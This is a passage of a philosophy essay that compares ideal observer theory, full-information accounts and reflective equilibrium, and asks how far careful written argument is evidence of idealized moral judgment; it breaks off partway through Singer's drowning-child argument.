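# Careful Written Argument and the Conditions of Idealized Moral Judgment

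## Three accounts of idealized moral judgment and their conditions

According to idealized-value theories in moral philosophy, whether a moral judgment is correct, or what is really good for a person, depends on what someone would judge or want under improved conditions. The usual improvements are full information, impartiality, coherence and freedom from bias. Three accounts have been especially influential. In ideal observer theory, right and wrong depend on the reactions of an imagined perfect judge. In full-information accounts, a person's good depends on what that person would want with complete knowledge. In reflective equilibrium, the justification of moral views depends on how they fit together after long reflection.

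Arguing well in writing is a narrower achievement. Suppose an essayist argues that a city may flood the farmland upstream to keep its own streets dry. She states her premises, supports them, answers the farmers' main objections and never contradicts herself. A reader may take that care as a sign of sound moral judgment even if she has the river levels wrong, has never seen a farm under water, and owns a house in the city. Which of the philosophers' conditions does the quality of her essay suggest she met? The same question now arises about language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text, including moral essays. An answer has to start with the conditions themselves, because the three accounts use similar words for rather different requirements.

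### The ideal observer

An ideal observer is an imagined judge, fully informed and impartial, whose reactions determine or indicate what is right. Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known modern defence in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's central formula, that to apply an ethical predicate to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. On this formula, the flooding is wrong if any ideal observer who considered it would react with the relevant kind of disapproval.

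Everything then depends on who counts as an ideal observer. An online entry from the Swiss university EPFL lists the six characteristics that Firth requires:

- Omniscience about non-moral facts: the observer knows every fact there is, apart from facts about what is right or wrong, good or bad.
- Omnipercipience: the observer can picture all events, and all the consequences of an act, as vividly as if they were present to the senses.
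- Disinterestedness: the observer has no interest in the fortunes of any particular person or group as such.
- Dispassionateness: the observer feels no emotion, such as jealousy or personal hatred, that attaches to particular individuals as such.
- Consistency: the observer reacts in the same way to the same act on every occasion.
- Normality in all other respects: apart from these five changes, the observer has an ordinary human psychology.

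EPFL notes that restricting the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts keeps the definition from being circular. If the observer already knew which acts were right, the definition could not explain what rightness is.

The flood essay helps to distinguish omniscience from omnipercipience, which are easily confused. An omniscient observer knows how many farms will flood, how deep the water will be and what each family will lose. An omnipercipient observer also imagines what it is like to watch the water come into the kitchen. A disinterested observer can care about homelessness or hunger wherever they occur, but cannot favour the city because it is the observer's own. Consistency requires only that the observer's reactions stay the same over time, so an observer could be consistent without holding any moral principles or offering any argument.

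Firth acknowledged how demanding these requirements are. In a remark that Ben-Moshe quotes, he wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer "will be a partial description of God."

*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) describes the resulting theory as absolutist and dispositional. It is dispositional because a moral claim concerns how an observer would react, whether or not any such observer exists. It is absolutist because the claim's truth does not vary with the person who makes it. A mayor who calls the flooding right and a farmer who calls it wrong therefore contradict each other, because both are talking about the reactions of the same imagined observer. This leaves open whether all ideal observers would react alike. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, argues that if they would agree on only some moral issues, the theory supports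 a position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith had already made the responses of a suitably placed spectator the standard of moral judgment. Ben-Moshe calls this older kind of theory "modest" because its spectator stays within human reach. Smith's version, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, starts from everyday approval. A bystander imagines being in another person's situation and approves when the resulting feeling matches the other person's. People judge one another this way all the time, and they learn to look at their own conduct from outside by noticing how others respond to them. They also learn that real bystanders are unreliable, because some lack the facts and some have a stake in the outcome. Since people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they come to imagine a bystander who is well informed and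 has no connection with either side. Smith holds that people must take this third person's point of view to weigh their own interests against somebody else's.

Ben-Moshe reads Smith as describing, or at least making room for, two stages in how far the spectator escapes the outlook of a particular society. At first the imagined spectator corrects for misinformation and self-interest but still applies the standards of the surrounding society, including its view of whose interests matter. Later the spectator becomes a representative of mankind, and "all concerned" comes to mean everyone an act affects. If people in the city have never thought they owed upstream farmers anything, an essayist at the first stage could be scrupulously fair among the townspeople and still leave the farmers out.

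Philosophers have used the ideal observer in different ways. Firth offered an analysis of what moral words mean, whereas Richard Brandt, in *Ethical Theory* (1959), used a similar figure mainly as a standard of correctness. Kawall also counts R. M. Hare, whose "archangel" plays the same part, among those who have relied on the idea. On a realist alternative, an act is right or wrong independently of anyone's response, and the responses of well-placed judges are only evidence about it. The reader of the flood essay has to find out how closely the essayist's position resembled the observer's, whether the observer's disapproval makes the flooding wrong or is only evidence that it is wrong.

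### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Right and wrong usually involve several people, but full-information accounts begin by asking what is good for one person. What she happens to want is a poor guide, because she may not know enough about her options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Ignorance can also hide a benefit, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire to try it but would love it. Full-information accounts still tie a person's good to her desires, but to those she would have if she were fully informed about the world and about what her options would be like. Those preferences, or some of them, determine what is good for her as she actually is.

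Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, and apart from moral considerations, that option does more for the person's well-being. Henry Sidgwick, Rawls, Hare and many others later endorsed or elaborated accounts of this type. Rosati (1995) calls the naturalistic versions "Ideal Advisor" accounts because the informed self in effect advises the actual one.

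Sobel argues that information gives a desire authority because informed desires respond to what an option would really be like. He compares the procedure to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organiser has people cleanse their palates between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time and varies the order. These steps give each taster a more accurate experience of each flavour without presupposing that one flavour is the right one to like. Sobel is replying to David Enoch, who thinks that idealizing makes sense only where there is an independent answer to find, as when someone puts a fresh battery in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. They disagree about the purpose of the improved conditions but can agree on what those conditions are.

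#### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt gives the most procedural version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asks what a desire would be like after "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). He calls this procedure cognitive psychotherapy. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt defines it as confronting a desire with relevant information by representing that information repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time.

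Hearing a fact once, or being able to recite it if asked, may not change a person's desire, so Brandt's definition requires her to bring the fact to mind repeatedly, vividly, and at a moment when the thought can affect the desire. Suppose one of the upstream farmers wants to stay on the flood plain. Under Brandt's procedure, she would think through in detail what the next flood would do to her house and animals, and what life in town would offer instead, and she would do this many times while deciding whether to stay. Her wish to stay would be rational if it survived this process and irrational if it disappeared.

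The name is misleading, as Sennett points out, because Brandt is not describing any actual school of therapy. He takes from clinical practice only the exposure of a patient to facts and logic. He excludes the prestige of another person, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce somebody else's values. The farmer's neighbour may tell her how often the river has risen but may not call her a fool for staying, and the city may not pay her to change her mind during the test.

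Brandt is mainly concerned with intrinsic desires, which are desires for a thing itself, apart from its consequences. In the definitions that Sennett quotes, a desire is irrational if it would not survive vivid awareness of knowable propositions, and rational otherwise. Brandt later described a rational desire as one that would survive cognitive psychotherapy or result from it. Both definitions depend on how a person would in fact respond to the facts, not on how she ought to respond. Brandt therefore accepts, while admitting that it may surprise people, that a desire counts as rational if someone learned it so firmly in childhood that no information can shift it.

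He then proposes replacing "good" with "rationally desired". He claims that philosophers can use the new term to make every identifiable point they have made with "good", and some further points that "good" cannot express. He applies the same test of facts and logic to actions and to whole moral systems, so an account of one person's desires becomes the first step in an account of morality.

#### Railton's advisor

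In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton changes the question that the informed person answers. He begins with a person's ordinary wants, or "subjective interests". He compares a thing's appeal to the sweetness of sugar, which depends on both the sugar and the person tasting it. Such wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, so they cannot by themselves settle what is desirable for the person.

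Railton therefore constructs an improved version of the actual person, A, called A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws of nature that bear on them. A+ also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's actual situation.

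His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows that milk would upset Lonnie's stomach further, that clear liquids would help, and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he wants milk.

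Railton appeals to what A+ would advise because A+ and A are in different situations, and what A+ wants for himself may be useless to A. For instance, A+ does not want more information because he already has all of it, while A may badly need some. Railton concedes that becoming A+ could change A's psychology so much that it disturbs the interests one hoped to discover, and he recommends caution about claims that ignore this. Other philosophers have also questioned whether anyone could hold all that vivid knowledge in mind.

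Railton also says that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances. Those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants, so his wish indicates what is good for Lonnie but doesn't make it good.

Murphy (1999) compares the two definitions. Railton requires full information and asks about second-order desires (desires about what to desire). Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts and asks whether the original desire would persist. In the farmer's case, Brandt would ask whether she would still want to stay, while Railton would ask what a perfectly informed version of her would want her to want, given her actual tastes, fears and attachments.

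Neither definition requires the person to be impartial. An account of what is good for someone doesn't need that requirement, but it has to be extended to cover right and wrong, and Railton extends it in the same paper. He proposes that what is morally right is what it would be rational to approve if the interests of everyone potentially affected counted equally, under conditions of full and vivid information. An act or arrangement is more or less right depending on how close it comes to this standard. To compare different people's interests, one could ask anybody with this information whether, all else equal, it would matter more to them to have one interest satisfied if they were the farmer or another satisfied if they were the householder in the city. Railton assumes that the answers would be fairly determinate and fairly stable from one person to the next.

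### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls starts from moral judgments people already hold and asks how they could become justified. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after she has revised each in light of the other. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, notes that the phrase also refers to the method of working towards that state and to the theory that reaching it is what justifies a belief.

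#### Considered judgments

The method usually starts from a selection of a person's moral judgments. Rawls admits only considered judgments, the ones most likely to show a person's moral capacities without distortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sorts his conditions under ability, opportunity and desire. The person must be able to reach the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. Her circumstances must allow her to reach it, so she must not be frightened or upset. She must also want to reach it, and someone who stands to gain or lose from the answer may not. Rawls also excludes judgments made with hesitation or little confidence, and the Harvard handout adds those that are unstable over time.

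An essayist who forms her view of the flood scheme the morning after water ruins her cellar fails two conditions, because she is upset and has a stake in the matter. She might meet every condition a year later, after selling the house. The conditions restrict only the circumstances of a judgment, not its content, so even a badly mistaken judgment can qualify as considered.

Considered judgments can be about anything from a single case to a first principle. Both "It was wrong of him to open the sluice at night" and "people ought to keep their promises" can be considered judgments. Rawls distinguishes judgments from principles by their role: judgments express a person's moral outlook, while principles are attempts to represent that outlook in general terms.

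#### The narrow form

In the narrow form of reflective equilibrium, a person begins with her considered judgments and proposes principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she changes one or the other, until no conflict remains. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that lying to save a life would not be wrong. This person can give up the judgment or add an exception to the principle. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as the rejection of religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points" that are open to revision.

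In narrow equilibrium, a person considers only principles that roughly match what she already believes and smooths out some irregularities, so her views change little. Knight describes the result as a systematic statement of views she held before theorizing, and he doubts that it gives her much to say to someone who asks why she holds them.

#### The wide form

Wide reflective equilibrium requires much more. The person has to consider every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and she may end up with very different views from those she began with. These arguments include thought experiments and what Rawls calls devices of representation, which are imagined situations for choosing principles. His original position is one such device, and Knight and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both note that the ideal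 observer is another. Someone seeking wide equilibrium can therefore use Firth's or Smith's figure as a tool, and keep or drop it depending on how well it fits with everything else she believes on reflection.

Norman Daniels gave the wide form its standard interpretation. He describes it as an attempt to bring three sets of beliefs into agreement: considered moral judgments, moral principles and relevant background theories. The background theories may concern what a person is, what role morality plays in society, or how economies and minds work. In the flood case, they would include a view of what owning land entitles a farmer to.

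Daniels worried that such agreement could come too easily, so he added an independence constraint, which requires the judgments that support the background theories to differ to some significant degree from those that support the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a failure to meet it. Someone judges that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. For further support, she cites the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice and that people are never responsible for their choices. If her only ground for the theory about responsibility is her original judgment, her beliefs agree with one another, but the principle has no more support than that judgment already gave it.

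Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide form of reflective equilibrium. In *A Theory of Justice* he compared his own principles with a few familiar rivals and claimed only that this comparison came closer to the ideal. He was also cautious about the method's results, and at one point described it as a kind of psychology that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Other defenders, including David Brink, think it can supply evidence of moral truth. T. M. Scanlon considers it the only defensible method, but holds that we can accept that a person was well informed and searched conscientiously without accepting that the resulting principles are justified. We would also want to examine the judgments she started from and the choices she made along the way.

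### What the accounts share

Firth idealizes a judge and draws a conclusion about what rightness is. Brandt and Railton idealize one person's wants and draw a conclusion about what is good for that person, leaving morality for a later step. Rawls and Daniels idealize a set of beliefs and draw a conclusion about which moral views a person is justified in holding. Because the conclusions differ, someone could do well by one account and badly by another. A selfish householder in the city, with complete and vivid knowledge of his own situation, might know exactly what is good for him and be no closer to knowing whether the flooding is right.

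These accounts differ greatly in the role they give to argument. An ideal observer only has to react, and a desire can pass or fail Brandt's test without anyone defending it. Railton's advisor forms a wish based on facts and need not justify it to anyone. Only wide reflective equilibrium requires weighing arguments, so its conditions most resemble what an essayist visibly does, though she does it for one conclusion and the method requires it across all her relevant beliefs.

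Every account requires some information, but the amount ranges from being "reasonably well informed" to omniscience. Every account also includes consistency in some form, and the accounts differ most in what they mean by it. The table compares the conditions. Its advisor column covers Railton's account of a person's good, and mentions his account of rightness where that adds something.

| Condition | Ideal observer | Cognitive psychotherapy | Full-information advisor | Reflective equilibrium | Shared by |
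|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Every non-moral fact | Relevant established facts | All facts about the person and the circumstances, with the relevant laws of nature | Reasonable knowledge at the start; background theories in the wide form | All four, in very different amounts |
| Vividness | Pictures all events as if perceiving them | Repeated and ideally vivid attention to the facts | Complete and vivid knowledge | No separate condition | All except reflective equilibrium |
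| Impartiality | No interest in particular people or groups as such | No condition | No condition for a person's good; equal weight for all interests in the account of rightness | No personal gain or loss from the answer | Ideal observer and reflective equilibrium; the advisor account for rightness only |
| Freedom from distorting influences | No emotions tied to particular individuals as such | No prestige, evaluative language, outside reward or punishment, or induced feelings | No errors of thought | No fear or upset at the time of judging | All four, with different lists |
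| Consistency or coherence | Same reaction to the same act | Correction by logic | No mistakes in choosing means to ends | Agreement between judgments and principles, and with background theories in the wide form | All four in name, with different requirements |
| Confidence or persistence | No condition beyond consistency | The desire survives repeated exposure to the facts | No condition | Confidence in the judgment; on some lists, stability over time | Cognitive psychotherapy and reflective equilibrium |
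| Survey of rival principles and arguments | No condition | No condition | No condition | Wide form only | Wide reflective equilibrium alone |
| Link to actual people | Ordinary human psychology in all other respects | The person's own desires | The person's own constitution and situation | The person's own judgments, open to revision | All four |

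## What careful written argument is, and what it could be evidence of

The usual standards for arguing carefully come from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, such as those in newspapers and political campaigns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair championed it as a separate field and wrote a popular textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*. Blair recalls in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the textbook introduced three criteria for judging the reasons someone offers for a claim. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for it.

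Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) define the criteria in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion. The premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

Suppose the essayist who defends flooding the farmland argues that the river will rise above the city wall this winter, that the fields upstream can hold the water, and that the soil will recover within a year. If she adds that most of the farmers voted against the mayor, that premise may be true but is irrelevant to whether the city may flood their fields. If her only premise is that the fields can hold the water, it is acceptable and relevant but far from sufficient, because it does not show that the city is entitled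 to use them. Johnson and Blair linked each criterion to a kind of fallacy. Hitchcock (2014), in a review of Blair's *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists these as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion.

Acceptability is a weaker requirement than truth. Theorists prefer it because the truth of a premise is often unclear, and they tie it to what the intended audience could rationally believe. If the latest official survey has the river levels wrong, the essayist's readers may still reasonably trust it, so a premise she takes from it is acceptable even though it is false. An ideal observer would know the real levels, so an argument can meet the logicians' standard and still fall short of full information. Blair himself concludes that the three criteria still have a place after thirty years of criticism, though in "much-modified roles".

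Premises can also meet all three criteria while the author ignores everything that counts against her conclusion. In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), Johnson therefore made anticipating and answering objections part of the concept of an argument. He calls the premises and conclusion the illative core and the replies to objections the dialectical tier. He wanted the theory to reflect what he kept finding in practice, and he held that an argument should both be rational and be seen to be rational. *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002) adds that rational persuasion takes place amid controversy, so an arguer who offers evidence but doesn't address the opposing case has done only part of the work.

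No author can answer every objection, because there may be no end to them. Wachsmuth and colleagues follow the logician T. Edward Damer in requiring an author to reply only to objections she can anticipate. Which objections she can anticipate depends partly on whom she has read and talked to. For example, an essayist who has never met a farmer could answer every objection her neighbours raise and miss the first one a farmer would make.

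A careful written argument, then, is a text whose premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion and which answers the main objections.

### Careful, fluent, persuasive and published

Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories of argument going back to Aristotle and sorted the qualities they describe into three groups. Cogency covers acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Effectiveness means persuading the intended audience, and it includes clear and appropriate style, good arrangement, emotional appeal and the impression that the author is credible. Reasonableness means helping to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and it includes rebutting foreseeable counterarguments. Careful argument here means argument that is cogent and rebuts foreseeable counterarguments, while fluency falls under effectiveness.

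To see how these qualities go together in practice, the researchers had people rate 320 short texts from online debate portals. The texts covered 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, with ten texts on each side. For each side, the researchers chose the five texts that an earlier crowd of raters had found most convincing and sampled five more to include weaker ones.

In a trial run, seven of the researchers rated 20 comments, and their agreement was low on every quality. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and chose three raters, two with doctorates and one doctoral student. These three scored every argumentative text from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 15 qualities, including overall quality. The table shows the majority scores for the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, with a 2 wherever all three disagreed. The agreement figure is Krippendorff's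 alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no more than chance) for the two raters who agreed most.

| Quality | Texts scored 1 | Texts scored 2 | Texts scored 3 | Agreement | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable premises | 84 | 169 | 51 | .46 | .66 |
| Relevant premises | 25 | 155 | 124 | .47 | .61 |
| Sufficient premises | 172 | 119 | 13 | .44 | .74 |
| Cogency as a whole | 150 | 131 | 23 | .44 | .84 |
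| Rebuttal of foreseeable objections | 231 | 72 | 1 | .27 | .68 |
| Clarity | 42 | 191 | 71 | .35 | .45 |
| Effectiveness as a whole | 184 | 111 | 9 | .45 | .81 |
| Reasonableness as a whole | 126 | 159 | 19 | .50 | .86 |

Most texts stayed on the subject, but few gave enough support for their conclusions, and only one received the top score for answering objections. That text opposed the ban on plastic bottles, gave references, and replied to the worry about plastic waste by pointing to compostable bottles. These results show that an argument can easily be relevant and clear without being careful, but they don't show how often moral philosophers answer objections, because debate posts are short.

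The ratings also help to separate care from fluency. Clarity correlated only moderately with cogency (.41), so a reader who judged these texts by how smoothly they read would often have misjudged their logic. Effectiveness correlated much more closely with cogency (.81), but the raters estimated how persuasive each text was and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, as persuasion experiments do. Because the same people scored both qualities, a good overall impression of a text could also have raised both scores.

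Persuasiveness is an unreliable sign of care in an argument. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss an argument that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life and that execution violates it. The argument is clear and its conclusion seems to follow, yet someone shaken by a recent murder may reject the first premise and not be persuaded. A crowd may also applaud a speech that gives hardly any reasons. Length can mislead as well. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth (2020) tested how well software could score the same 15 qualities from the wording alone. The software had moderate success on most of them, but a length bias in the collection of texts meant the results were not fully valid.

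Publication is different again, because it reflects a decision by an editor or publisher. Some editors insist on replies to objections, while others care more about whether a piece is topical, original or likely to sell. A careful essay can therefore go unpublished for years while careless work appears on the front page.

### The text, its author and the body of writing

Care is a property of a text, while the conditions philosophers set for idealized moral judgment apply to a judge, a person with desires or a person's set of beliefs. If an essay omits the interests of farmers, for example, a reader has to infer whether its author is indifferent to them. Anyone who infers the quality of an author's judgment from an essay therefore has to allow for other explanations of the text. A colleague may have pointed out the strongest objection, an editor may have removed a contradiction, or a debating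 society may have told the author which side to take.

A body of moral writing by many authors has properties that its individual texts may lack. A thousand essays on flood schemes can each be consistent and still contradict one another. Together they may contain every important fact about rivers, soil and compensation, even though no author knows more than a fraction of them. The collection may also be lopsided, however hard each author tries to be fair. If only householders in the city write essays, the farmers' experience will be missing.

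Inferences from individual essays to the whole collection, or the reverse, therefore need separate support. Showing that most of the thousand essays are careful doesn't establish that their authors together considered every serious principle. The collection could also cover all of those principles even if no single author considered more than two.

### When a feature is evidence of a condition

A feature of a text tracks a condition if the feature is more likely when the condition holds than when it does not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the people who write about flood schemes are well informed, and that 80% of the well-informed authors write carefully, while 40% of the others do.

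In a hypothetical group of 1,000 authors, 300 are well informed, and 240 of those write carefully. Of the other 700, 280 write carefully. That makes 520 careful authors, of whom 240, or about 46%, are well informed. Seeing that an essay is careful therefore raises the chance that its author is well informed from 30% to about 46%, but the author is still more likely to be poorly informed.

The strength of the evidence lies in the likelihood ratio, which divides the rate of careful writing among the well informed by the rate among everyone else. Here it is 80/40, or 2. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

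(30/70) × (80/40) = 60/70, or about 46%.

If uninformed authors also wrote carefully 80% of the time, as well-informed authors do, the ratio would be 1 and the chance that the author is well informed would stay at 30%. People who say that "knowledgeable people write like this" give only the top half of the ratio, and the bottom half matters just as much. To estimate the bottom half, we have to find uninformed authors and see how often they write carefully.

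With the original numbers, a careless essay is stronger evidence than a careful one. Of the 480 authors who write carelessly, only 60 are well informed, so the chance that the author is well informed falls from 30% to 12.5%. The starting rate matters too. If only 5% of authors were well informed, a careful essay would raise the chance to less than 10%. Careful writing could even lower the chance that its author is well informed. Suppose the engineers who know the river best are busy and write hurriedly, so that only 40% of the well informed write carefully, while 80% of the others, many of them practised columnists, do. The chance would then fall from 30% to about 18%.

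If a journal accepts only careful essays and looks at nothing else, every essay in it has the same 46% chance of having a well-informed author, and a reader who notices that one of them is careful learns nothing more about its author. The journal's acceptance is evidence beyond the essay's carefulness only if its editors also check something else, such as the river levels.

All these figures concern a single condition, and each condition needs its own ratio. Care might be good evidence that an author is well informed, weak evidence that she is impartial, and no evidence that she has any idea what it is like to lose a farm.

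### Meeting some conditions better

Even if care did show that an author was unusually well informed, her judgment might still not be close to an ideal observer's. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) describes a similar problem in economics. It shows that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the remaining conditions is, in general, no longer the best policy. A standard textbook example is a monopoly whose factory pollutes. The monopolist charges a high price, so it sells less and pollutes less. Breaking up the monopoly corrects one fault, but output and pollution both rise, and people may end up worse off.

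Moral judgment can have the same structure. Suppose the farmers would lose 100 units from the flooding, on whatever scale an ideal observer would use. The essayist knows about only 60 of those units. She also has friends among the farmers, so she counts their losses at one and a half times their real weight, which makes her estimate 90. If she puts her friendships aside but learns nothing more, her estimate falls to 60. If she learns about all the losses but keeps her partiality, it rises to 150. Either correction alone moves her estimate further from 100, but making both brings it to 100.

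Skill in argument can also hide mistakes. Imagine a campaigner who has decided that the farms must flood, whatever the evidence turns out to be. At first he contradicts himself and ignores obvious objections, so an attentive reader can see that something is wrong. With practice he removes the contradictions, drops the weak premises and prepares replies to objections. His conclusion has not changed, but a reader will find it harder to locate the mistake. He need not be dishonest, since myside bias, the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes, could have the same effect without his noticing.

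Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that improving one condition doesn't guarantee a better judgment, so anyone who argues from one to the other has to address the remaining conditions too. It doesn't show that improvement usually does harm. If the essayist's only fault were not knowing the river levels, learning them would help her.

### Why the conditions matter

Whether care can substitute for the philosophers' conditions also depends on what those conditions are for, a question David Enoch pressed in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He objects to theories of a person's good, reasons for action or morality on which idealized responses determine what is valuable. As Sobel explains, Enoch thinks such theories face a dilemma. Basing value on people's actual desires has an obvious rationale but gives hopeless results, because people want things that harm them. Idealizing those desires improves the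 results, but defenders then cannot explain why the idealized desires should have authority without abandoning the view that desires determine value.

Enoch considers four explanations for why a theory would idealize the judge. The natural one is that better conditions make a judge more reliable, as a good battery makes a watch more reliable. The judge would then be detecting value rather than creating it. Another explanation is that idealized theories fit people's firm convictions about what is good. Enoch replies that many different theories could be made to fit those convictions, so a theory needs further support.

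David Lewis suggested a third explanation, that people already try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch answers that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value to discover. Finally, a defender could admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealized desires as a replacement that keeps its central parts. Enoch concedes that his objection does not defeat this revisionary position. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit.

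Sobel thinks Enoch missed the rationale that the ice cream tasting illustrates, which is that accurate information connects a desire to the real option without assuming which option is best. A person who wants something under a false impression wants it, in a sense, only as she imagines it. Henry Sidgwick's standard for an informed desire was "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Sobel adds that philosophers who wanted to rig a theory to produce answers they already liked would hardly choose an idealization whose answers are so hard to learn.

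He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thinks they are, because a person's good should not be alien to who she is now. But a visitor who asks locals where to eat does not find the desires she would form with their knowledge alien to her.

Sobel has a good answer for information and vividness, at least in a theory of one person's good, which is all he claims to defend. His answer does not extend easily to impartiality. A householder could foresee every effect of the flooding with perfect accuracy and still care only about his own street, so accuracy would not explain why an ideal judge must be disinterested. Enoch maintains his objection in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

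A blog post, *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), defends idealization on other grounds. If a person's disapproval were enough to make something wrong for her, she could never be mistaken about right and wrong, and reflection would be pointless. An idealized standard allows for error and progress. The first commenter objects that a person should think something wrong because of the reasons her idealized self would have, not merely because that self would disapprove. If the commenter is right, a careful essay can be useful even if its author falls short of the ideal, because it gives reasons that readers can check for themselves, though they may lack the facts or experience to check them well.

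The dispute affects how far care can serve as a proxy, an observable feature that people use in place of one they cannot observe. Suppose the conditions matter only because they make a judge more reliable about moral facts that exist independently. Care can then be judged the same way, by how often it accompanies correct conclusions. If careful essays were right as often as well-informed and impartial judges, a reader would lose nothing by relying on the essays. Testing this would require cases where people already know the right answer on other grounds.

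Suppose instead that the judgment made under those conditions is what makes an answer correct. An essay's careful argument could still be evidence of what that judgment would be, much as an exit poll is evidence of an election result. But if the essay's conclusion differed from that judgment, the judgment would stand, just as the vote count stands when it differs from the poll.

### Predicting an ideal observer

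If an ideal observer's verdict decides what is right, people need some way to predict it. Critics such as Linda Zagzebski doubt that they can. She says that effort may make people impartial, but that it is much harder for them to imagine how they would respond if they were omniscient. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that nobody has to take up the observer's position. A zoologist can predict how a bat will react without being able to navigate by echo, and people can likewise know what an ideal observer would approve of if their beliefs about it are reliable. They can know this without being certain of it or knowing that they know it.

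The comparison with the bat is incomplete because a zoologist can test a prediction by watching the bat, but nobody can watch an ideal observer. Kawall answers that knowledge requires only a reliable method, whether or not its user can prove it reliable. That may be enough for someone to have moral knowledge, but a reader deciding how much weight to give a careful essay also has to estimate how reliable careful argument is.

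Kawall recommends more direct sources of evidence. One is the conduct and advice of exemplary people such as Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and knew closely how poor people lived. Another is conversation. Here he draws on Marilyn Friedman, who argues that other people often notice biases we cannot see in ourselves. A written reply to objections is a weaker check than conversation, because the author chooses which objections to answer and nobody interrupts her.

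Kawall also expects that as people learn the relevant facts and become aware of their biases, their judgments "will come to mirror" those of ideal observers. This is plausible when knowledge and fairness improve together, as he describes, but much less so when only one improves, as the essayist's estimates of the farmers' losses show.

He accepts that some facts will remain out of reach, such as unforeseeable consequences or a skilled liar's motives. In such cases he distinguishes a right action from a justified one, meaning one that is appropriate given what the agent could know, when her ignorance is not her fault. If the essayist relied in good faith on the faulty survey, she could be justified in supporting the flooding even though it was wrong. The care in her essay would then help to show that she was justified, but would not settle whether the city should have opened the gates.

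## Consistency within a single argument

Careful argument comes closer to guaranteeing consistency than it does to guaranteeing any of the other conditions. If the essayist who defends flooding the farmland writes on one page that the fields will recover within a year, and on another that they never will, one of her premises is false and nobody can reasonably accept both, so her essay fails the informal logicians' test of acceptable premises. An essay that passes the test is free of at least the obvious contradictions, and a reader can confirm this by reading it, without knowing anything about its author.

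### What a valid argument establishes

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This is stricter than the logicians' criterion of sufficiency, which requires only enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion. But validity concerns only the relation between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument may have false or even contradictory premises. Contradictory premises can never all be true, whether or not the conclusion is, so any conclusion follows validly from them.

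Someone who sees that an argument is valid learns that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true. She can avoid this inconsistency by accepting the conclusion or by rejecting a premise, and validity does not determine which she should do.

### The drowning child

Peter Singer's article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known modern example. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will muddy his clothes. He explains this judgment with a general principle and applies the principle to famine relief. In outline, the argument runs:

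1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
3. By giving to aid agencies, well-off people can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
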